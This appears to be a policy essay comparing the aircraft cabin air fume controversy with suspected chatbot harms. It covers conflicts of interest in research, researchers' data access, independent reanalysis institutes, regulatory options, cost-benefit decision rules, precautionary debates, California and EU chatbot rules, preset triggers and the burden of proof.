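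A party's interests don't always predict its position. The pilots' union BALPA had supplied the evidence of illness for the Committee on Toxicity's first review, but it told the House of Lords in 2007 that nobody should assume a single cause. It thought disruptive work patterns were exhausting many pilots and wanted a separate investigation of fatigue.

Makers of filters and safer oils have a more obvious commercial interest. BALPA's memorandum mentions a presentation by the filter manufacturer Pall to a working group on aviation health. Learmount's *Solution to cabin air contamination looms* reports that the French oil company NYCO has spent years looking for less toxic lubricants. NYCO would gain if regulators restricted the additives in use today. A document from the Aircraft Cabin Air Conference profiles an equipment manufacturer alongside the campaign group GCAQE and Michaelis Aviation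 Consulting. The consultancy belongs to Susan Michaelis, who led the survey of Boeing 757 pilots and the best-known case series on illness after exposure to fumes.

Expert witnesses can have a similar conflict, because lawyers on either side look for experts whose opinions help their client. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in The Lancet suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Wakefield had not disclosed that lawyers preparing to sue vaccine manufacturers were paying him. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, after vaccination rates in Britain had fallen and partly recovered.

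None of this makes the crews' evidence wrong, just as government funding doesn't make Cranfield's measurements wrong. The right test for both is whether someone with the opposite interest could check the data and would have reached the same result.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Research on social media gives some idea of how far industry ties could spread in research on AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules.

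| Articles | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one author had a tie that the journal's rules covered | 49% |
| A reader could find a tie somewhere in the article | 20% |
| The authors declared a competing interest | 13% |

Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie to a company. About a third of the papers with a known academic editor went to an editor with a recent company tie, and the journals disclosed none of these ties. The true numbers are probably higher, because public records revealed only 14% of the years of company funding that editors listed on their CVs.

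Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had industry ties, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had ties, so journals may struggle to find experienced reviewers without them.

An industry tie doesn't prove bias, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues didn't test whether authors with ties reached more favourable conclusions. They found that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, about average in research on mental health, and unusually rare in research on how platforms' structure affects what spreads. This pattern fits the worry that companies steer attention towards users' choices and away from design, but it could also arise because companies collaborate on topics where they have useful data.

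### What AI companies control

AI companies have what independent researchers usually lack: the conversations, the number of people exposed, and the ability to randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Even outside estimates, such as the one by Mengesha and colleagues, can depend on what a company chooses to publish.

Company employees also help produce much of the best evidence. OpenAI staff worked with MIT on the four-week trial of ChatGPT, and Anthropic staff worked on the search of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Both studies included findings unwelcome to the companies, so company involvement doesn't guarantee a flattering result. But outsiders can't tell which questions the companies chose not to study or which results they didn't publish.

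Independent researchers work around the problem by modifying models that anyone can download, paying people to stop using ChatGPT, asking users to donate their logs, or sending chatbots scripted questions. Each method misses something a company could see, such as how millions of ordinary users behave after an update. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it.

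### Researchers' right to data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large". Researchers can use it in two ways:

- They can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of views.
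- They can ask a national regulator to approve access to internal data. They must work for a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The regulator then orders the company to provide it, although the company can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's mental and physical wellbeing. The Commission's detailed rules list the results of companies' own experiments among the data researchers might request, so requests could reveal trials a company never published.

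However, the law has no category for chatbots. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million, and the Commission began to consider designating it. But if a designation covered only search, OpenAI could argue that a conversation about loneliness was not covered. A companion app with fewer EU users than the threshold would not be designated, even if its users were the most vulnerable.

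In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. The procedure for internal data opened only on 29 October 2025, more than a year and a half after the Act came fully into force. Under both procedures, the company decides what it records, so researchers can't obtain measurements it never made.

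### How well the remedies have worked

Preregistration means that researchers publish their main outcome and method of analysis before they see the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials on heart disease that a US government institute had funded. Before 2000, researchers didn't have to register a main outcome in advance, and 17 of the 30 trials published in that period found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those years, but the drop suggests that researchers had often picked a favourable outcome after seeing the results, even without a company paying them. Preregistration can't fix a bad plan, and a company can still preregister a trial that is too short to detect dependence.

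Access to raw data lets sceptics check how researchers handled their results. In 2001 researchers in a trial sponsored by the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine concluded that the drug was effective and generally well tolerated in adolescents. In 2015 Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the patient records and found that it had worked no better than a placebo and had increased suicidal behaviour. They needed the individual case reports because the original paper had described some suicidal behaviour in vaguer terms. By the time of the reanalysis, many doctors had prescribed the drug to teenagers.

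Opponents who run a study together can settle arguments about method before anyone knows the answer. In 2007 the British pilots' union BALPA was proud to belong to a coalition of aircraft and engine manufacturers, airlines, oil companies and regulators that would investigate cabin air, and it expected "unimpeachable scientific rigour". Despite this cooperation, the sample in the British measurements that followed was too small. It included no major fume event, and the two sides still disagree.

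A joint study also needs equal access to the data. For the 2020 US election, Meta let academics design preregistered experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta didn't pay them, and they had the final say over what they published, but Meta's employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called this arrangement "independence by permission". Other researchers later found that Meta had temporarily changed its news feed during the experiments to limit misinformation, which may have made the ordinary feed look better than it normally is.

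### The Health Effects Institute

Pooled funding limits a sponsor's influence over the scientist. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 and have funded it in roughly equal shares. Neither controls its choice of projects or its conclusions. One committee of scientists selects the research, and a separate one reviews the results.

The institute's most important test concerned Harvard's Six Cities study. Dockery, Pope and colleagues (1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other differences, the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the cleanest. When the agency used this result to justify strict limits on fine particles in 1997, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality,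 but it asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis.

The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, of the University of Ottawa, that had played no part in the original work. The team first compared a sample of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates. It found a few errors, including some missing follow-up time, but correcting them barely changed the result. The team then tested many other statistical models and possible confounders. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28%, almost the same as Harvard's 26%. It also found a greater risk among people with less education, which the original researchers had not reported.

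The reanalysis succeeded partly because both sides had helped to pay for it before they knew the answer. The scientists could also examine confidential records without publishing them, which would be essential for chat logs. But the reanalysis didn't end the political dispute. A congressional committee subpoenaed the data in 2013. In January 2021 the agency adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose raw data weren't available, but a court struck it down within weeks.

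A similar institute for AI could take money from several developers and a government, commission trials that no single company would choose to run, and let approved scientists analyse logs on a secure system. Getting the logs would be the main difficulty. The Harvard researchers who held the air pollution data had good reason to want their findings confirmed, but an AI company that suspects its product is harmful has much less reason to volunteer its records. The institute would probably need a legal right to demand them.

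## What regulators do while causation is unsettled

Regulators usually have to decide what to do about a suspected harm long before anyone has established its cause. They have seven main options, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with an example of each from the cabin air dispute.

| Response | Example | Does it change what people breathe? |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure the public | UK minister's answer, 2026 | No |
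| Commission research | Five US laws since 2000 | No |
| Require reports | US law of 2024 | No |
| Require sensors or logs | US Senate bill of 2026 | Only if pilots can act on a warning |
| Require cheap, reversible fixes | Changes to the BAe 146's air system | Yes, if they work |
| Restrict or redesign the product | Boeing 787, US House bill of 2025 | Yes |
| Compensate the injured | Award to an Australian flight attendant | No, though the cost may encourage prevention |

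Governments have mostly chosen the first three options. Manufacturers and airlines made most of the changes that reduced exposure, and they had commercial reasons to do so.

### Reassurance and research

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the UK health department about the effects of repeated exposure to contaminated cabin air. The health minister's reply, *Air Pollution* (Kinnock, 2026), cites the Committee on Toxicity's conclusion that the reported concentrations are unlikely to harm crews, but leaves out the committee's warning that data on fume events are scarce. The reply relies mostly on measurements from normal flights, although the question was about contaminated air.

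In the United States, Congress has ordered work on cabin air in five laws, passed in 2000, 2003, 2012, 2018 and 2024. The first law led to a National Research Council study, which reported in 2002, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Proposed Implementation of Cabin Air Quality Recommendations*. The 2018 law required the FAA to report within 18 months on whether bleed-air sensors were feasible and worth the money, and to commission the research from a university centre that had dissolved in 2014. The FAA didn't sign a contract with the centre's former members until July 2020, and then allowed up to 54 months and $1.4 million for the work. In 2024 Congress set a new deadline for the same study, which the agency now lists as complete.

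The 2024 law also ordered a broader study by the National Academies and gave the FAA three years to arrange it. Within a year after the study ends, the FAA "may" propose new rules, but it is not required to. If the study took two years from early 2026, when the National Academies were still choosing the committee, a proposal might not appear until 2029.

Regulators in Australia and Europe have also examined cabin air without settling whether it causes harm. CASA, the Australian regulator, set up the Expert Panel on Aircraft Air Quality in 2007, seven years after the Senate's report. The panel described the results of earlier research as "indeterminate". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked in 2009 whether it should regulate cabin air. One reply came from Michaelis (2010), who had lost her medical clearance to fly after repeated exposures and then researched the subject. The agency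 ended the exercise in 2012 without proposing a rule, saying that nobody had established a causal link. European transport unions have since turned to the body that writes voluntary technical standards and are still working towards one for cabin air, according to the ETF's *Air quality*.

Some of this research was useful, particularly the sensor tests. But none of these governments said beforehand what result would make them act, so an inconclusive study could always lead to another one.

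### The reporting system that Congress asked for

The 2024 law required the FAA to create, within 180 days, a standard system for airline employees to report fumes voluntarily. The National Academies' *Securing Growth and Robust Leadership in American Aviation Act* (2024) reproduces the text, which entitles anyone who files a report to a copy of it and a confirmation.

On the 180th day, the FAA issued its non-binding guidance to airlines on the content of their reports. The guidance gives employees no way to report anything themselves, but the FAA lists it as the step that addresses this part of the law. Ten months later, nearly 40 members of Congress sent the agency a letter urging it to finish the system and asking for a similar one for passengers (Office of Representative Pappas, 2025).

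Even with a working system, the law forbids the FAA to publish details of individual events. It also forbids the agency to assume that a report is accurate when making rules or taking enforcement action, unless somebody has validated it. These restrictions sensibly protect against false and coincidental reports, but hardly any aircraft carry instruments that could confirm a smell, so it isn't clear how anyone would validate most reports.

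Australia's 2026 circular also focuses on training and reporting. CASA requires larger airlines to train crews for smoke and fumes, but most of its other advice is optional.

### What reduced exposure

The Australian Senate went further than most official bodies. Its eight recommendations in 2000 covered nearly every option in the table:

- Make the manufacturer's changes to the BAe 146's air system compulsory.
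- Test cabin air during fume events, under a compulsory programme.
- Fit better filters to all airliners.
- Fund medical research, and review the safety of a widely used engine oil.
- Ask a retired judge or similar figure to review crew members' failed and delayed compensation claims, and add "aerotoxic syndrome" to the codes used in such cases.

The remaining recommendation asked CASA to reconsider its monitoring rules and the advice from accident investigators that it had rejected after a 1997 incident.

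The modifications went ahead under CASA's oversight, but compulsory testing didn't become normal practice. More than 25 years later, airliners still generally carry no equipment that can measure a fume event. The proposed filters would have done little about oil, because they clean only recirculated air and let vapours through.

Some evidence suggests that changes to the BAe 146 helped. About 140 crew members at Ansett had once held medical certificates excusing them from flying on it. Ansett told the Senate that by October 2000 nearly 80% of the excused flight attendants had returned to the aircraft without reporting significant ill effects. The airline had an interest in saying so, and some of the attendants had sought the exemption only as a precaution. The result also doesn't show whether the earlier symptoms came from poisoning or a nocebo effect, since less oil would reduce both exposure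 and smell, but that hardly matters to a regulator trying to keep people well.

Airlines and manufacturers have since made other changes voluntarily. Delta began replacing the auxiliary power units on its Airbus A320 family in 2022 and had done about 90% of the work by 2025. Airbus found that most fume events on the A320 involved fluid entering that unit through an air inlet on the aircraft's belly. Aviación al Día reports that Airbus is now moving the inlet to the top of the fuselage on the A321neo and A321XLR. Airbus has also planned better filters that airlines could add to existing aircraft, according to Broderick's *Airbus, Operators Study On-Aircraft Fume Anomalies*.

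Such fixes don't always work. The person who complained confidentially to the ATSB about an Australian airline said that one aircraft had five air quality events in a single month of 2025, even though its auxiliary power unit had been replaced twice in early 2024. *'Dirty Little Secret'* (Berg, 2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in January 2026 accuses Airbus of refusing simple measures because it wanted to save money.

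The most thorough change is in the Boeing 787. Its cabin air comes from electrically driven compressors, as Bagshaw notes, so a leaking engine seal can't contaminate it. Boeing chose the design mainly to save fuel. It doesn't prevent every fume event, since fans, wiring and ovens can still burn, and Australian investigators have examined a case of smoke and fumes on a 787. But the aircraft could help researchers test whether engine oil makes crews ill. If it does, those who fly mostly on the 787 should be healthier than colleagues who fly similar routes on other aircraft.

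The *Safe Air on Airplanes Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill, would eventually require all aircraft to supply cabin air without using bleed air, as the 787 does. It would ban bleed air from new designs and require filters on newly built aircraft after seven years. Manufacturers would have 30 years to stop building existing designs that use bleed air, and an aircraft built in the last of those years could easily fly for another 25 years.

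The Senate's Cabin Air Safety Act, introduced in August 2026, would instead require sensors on every airliner operating in the United States within 180 days. Sensors could show pilots which engine is leaking so that they can shut off the air coming from it, though they wouldn't clean the air. The deadline looks unrealistic because so few sensors have been tried in flight. The bill's supporters include the main crew unions and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, according to the Office of Congressman John Garamendi. A third bill, summarised in BillTrack50's *Airline Travelers Right to Know Act* (2025), would make airlines tell passengers and crew about exposure to toxic fumes. All three went to congressional committees.

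### Paying people before the general question is settled

Courts can compensate one person without deciding whether cabin air harms crews in general. Alysia Chew, an Australian flight attendant, won her case because a tribunal accepted that fumes on a BAe 146 had aggravated an existing illness. The Senate heard of several other successful claims.

A scheme that covers a whole occupation needs a general rule, which is harder to justify. The Independent Medical Expert Group's *The Aircraft Cockpit and Cabin Air Contamination by Bleed Air* (2020) considered the evidence on behalf of the scheme that compensates British military personnel. It noted that the reported symptoms can be disabling but come without verifiable clinical signs, and that scans and routine laboratory tests are negative. A scheme could still pay for medical examinations, as the German insurer does for crew members who feel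 ill after a fume event. Examinations cost little and don't require anyone to decide what caused the illness.

### When a measure is worth its cost

A simple rule can help regulators choose among these options. They should act if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the exposure causes the harm, H is the harm that the measure would avert if it does, and C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits that people lose.

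Suppose a country's regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that fumes cause lasting illness. If they do, the harm is $100 million a year. Extra inspections of engine seals would prevent a fifth of that harm, and filters on every aircraft would prevent the rest.

| Measure | Cost per year | Harm averted per year if fumes are to blame | Expected harm averted at 10% | Probability needed to justify it |
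|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | $1 million | $20 million | $2 million | 5% |
| Filters | $40 million | $80 million | $8 million | 50% |

The regulator should require the inspections now, but the filters would be a poor use of money unless the probability that fumes cause illness rose to 50%. Each measure needs a different amount of proof, so the regulator can't decide on both by asking only whether anyone has proved the link.

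Some measures can be justified whichever causal explanation is right. Even if oil fumes aren't toxic, their smell might alarm people and cause $10 million of illness a year through a nocebo effect. The inspections would still prevent a fifth of that, or $2 million, which is enough to cover their cost. A measure that relieves symptoms whatever their cause is worth more than the basic rule suggests, because the regulator can count its benefits under both explanations.

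The rule also shows when to wait for better evidence. Suppose a $5 million study would show for certain whether fumes cause lasting illness, and there is a 10% chance it finds that they do. If it does, the filters would produce a net benefit of $40 million a year, or $800 million over 20 years. The study is therefore worth about $80 million on average, even though the filters aren't yet worth buying.

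However, a study is worth this much only if it can find the answer and the regulator would act on it. At one fume event per 2,000 flights, Cranfield University's study of 100 flights had about a 5% chance of including one. A study with a 5% chance of detecting the harm would be worth only about $4 million here, less than it cost. If the regulator would not act on the result, the study would be worth nothing to this decision.

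Waiting makes most sense when a measure is hard to reverse, such as refitting a whole fleet, and least sense when the harm is hard to reverse. In the example, the regulator can require inspections while the study runs and wait for the results before deciding on a refit.

### The case for precaution

In practice nobody knows p precisely, and people disagree about which way to err. Supporters of precaution say regulators have tended to act too late. Their best-known evidence is *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies by the European Environment Agency (2001). A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common form until 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch estimate in the collection is that a ban in 1965, when the link with a cancer called mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have prevented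 about 34,000 people from falling ill and saved €19 billion.

One objection is that the agency chose these cases because the warnings proved correct. Hansen and Tickner addressed this in a second volume, published in 2013, by examining 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a risk that wasn't real. In many of the others, the risk was real or the evidence was still unsettled.

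That is a useful correction, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. The 88 cases came from critics' lists, not a random sample of warnings, and an unsettled case may still be a false alarm. The people who compiled the evidence also had a view. David Gee, who co-edited both volumes, later judged it more likely than not that cabin air makes crews ill.

### The case against precaution

False alarms can hurt people. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain of swine flu that never spread. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse, for every 100,000 people who received it.

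A warning can also do harm by driving people away from something that helps them. In 2003 and 2004 the US drug regulator warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) found that adolescents' use of the drugs then fell by 31% compared with the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, used as a proxy for suicide attempts, rose by 22%. This harm is itself disputed, because completed suicides didn't change and critics considered the proxy poor. But regulators face much the same dilemma with chatbots, since some people who confide in one may have nobody else to talk to.

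C should include the lost benefits, which advocates of precaution can overlook, and H should include the potential harm, which industry can overlook. Saccharin, one of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms, shows why it helps to start with a mild measure, which does little harm if it turns out to be mistaken and is easy to undo. After the sweetener caused cancer in rats, the US regulator proposed a ban in 1977. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the mechanism behind the cancer in rats didn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

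### How much proof chatbot rules require

Governments have moved faster on chatbots than on cabin air, partly because many of their measures don't depend on proof that chatbots cause harm.

| Measure | What somebody has to show |
|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry | Nothing about causation |
| California's SB 243, duties on companies | Nothing about causation |
| California's SB 243, private lawsuits | That a breach of the law injured the claimant |
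| State attorneys general's suits | Usually, that the company's claims were misleading |
| Suits by families | That the chatbot more likely than not contributed to one person's injury or death |
| Voluntary changes | Whatever the company decides |

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so an inquiry is a quick way to obtain evidence that companies would otherwise keep private. However, an inquiry doesn't oblige them to change anything.

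California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York's similar law requires reminders for users of any age.

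These duties impose little burden, so even a small chance that they prevent serious harm could justify them. But the reminders might prevent almost no harm if users ignore them. Companies could test this by randomly varying the timing or wording and comparing what users do next. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence in this way, and argue that lawmakers should consider predictions, simulations and tests as well as harms that have already occurred.

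From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must also tell California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The number will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean more distress, more users or software that recognises distress better. The law doesn't require companies to report how many conversations they had.

Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI systems from providing therapy, although licensed therapists can still use AI for administrative work. The decision rule requires much stronger evidence for a ban than for a reminder, because a ban also removes whatever help people were getting. A ban may be justified if chatbots keep people from seeing a therapist they would otherwise see, but much less so if those people would otherwise get no help.

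The attorneys general are suing instead. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The alleged failures include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that its protections for different age groups are "industry-leading" and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

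In a typical consumer protection case, a state has to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead people, but not that the product caused any particular death. Test results and chat logs could be enough to show that ChatGPT behaved less safely than OpenAI had implied. The families who are suing have to prove more, because they must connect the chatbot with what happened to one person. But a company could answer the states' objection by making more modest claims, without making its chatbot any safer.

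Companies have also changed their products voluntarily, often after lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025 and parental controls in September. In November Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The companies didn't have to wait for a trial or a ruling to make these changes, and OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update within days. But a company can drop a voluntary measure just as quickly. Sudden restrictions may also distress people who rely on a chatbot, so phasing them in is safer. The rise in anxious and suicidal language on Reddit after earlier changes suggests such distress.

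### Triggers set in advance

A preset trigger is a rule, set before the data arrive, that specifies which measured result will lead to which response. The U.S. Senate bill on cabin air contains one. If a report indicates that fumes left someone needing more than first aid, the FAA must open an investigation, whether or not anyone has shown that the fumes were toxic. As drafted, the investigation must begin "not less than 7 days" after the report, which sets an earliest start date, though the sponsors presumably wanted a deadline. Under the bill, a silent sensor doesn't prove the air was clean, so an airline couldn't use one to avoid an investigation.

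This trigger responds to single events, which suits an acute illness, but a diffuse harm needs a trigger based on a rate. Article 88 of the EU's medical device rules comes close, but an increase in the rate leads only to a report, and the authorities decide on any further action.

Suppose an auditor checks 2,000 randomly chosen conversations about self-harm each month, and the chatbot normally responds badly in 40 of them, or 2%. The developer has agreed to restore the previous model if the monthly count of bad responses reaches 60.

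| True failure rate | Expected failures per month | Chance of reaching 60 in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 40 | About 0.2% |
| 2.5% | 50 | About 9% |
| 4% | 80 | About 99% |

A false alarm would occur roughly once in 50 years. The trigger would almost certainly detect a doubling within a month, but it could take a year or more to detect a 25% rise. A second trigger based on the yearly total would better detect small, lasting increases.

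The main advantage of setting a threshold in advance is that both sides have to argue about it before they know whom it will favour. The response to crossing it should also be mild enough that people will tolerate an occasional false alarm. This is a reason to prefer restoring an older model for a week over a permanent ban.

A developer that measures its own failure rate can keep it just below a trigger's limit by changing how it classifies borderline replies, which is why the example has an outside auditor. A trigger also covers only the harm its designers thought of. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to revise thresholds, and the measures behind them, as technology changes, which is reasonable as long as nobody can raise a threshold after the data have crossed it.

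### Who should have to prove what

A manufacturer's burden of proof can be weaker in practice than on paper, as it is for cabin air in airliners. US rules require the manufacturer to show that the air is free of harmful concentrations of gases and vapours, both in normal operation and after any "probable" failure, which the Federal Aviation Administration defines as one expected at least once in the life of each aircraft. But the rules set numerical limits only for carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and ozone. Oil fumes contain very little carbon monoxide, so an aircraft could meet every limit while oil leaked into its cabin. Once the aircraft is in service, crews who think the air has harmed them effectively have to prove it.

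Chatbots have no equivalent approval, so the burden of proof falls on critics from the start. Reversing it completely would be unreasonable, because no developer can prove that a product harms nobody. Even ruling out a small average effect could take a trial with more than 12,000 people, and the developer might have replaced the model before the trial ended.

A fairer arrangement would separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. The developer holds the logs and can run experiments cheaply, so it should have to measure specified harms and let independent researchers check the results. The regulator should then have to show that the evidence justifies a restriction, with stronger evidence required for more burdensome restrictions. Both duties should grow with the number of users, since a tiny risk matters more when a billion people are exposed.

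The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. It covers software released after 9 December 2026, and the injuries it covers include medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants still have to make their case, but a court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. It must also presume causation if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a causal link is likely. A company that never kept logs would have none to disclose, so regulators would also need to specify which records companies must keep and for how long.
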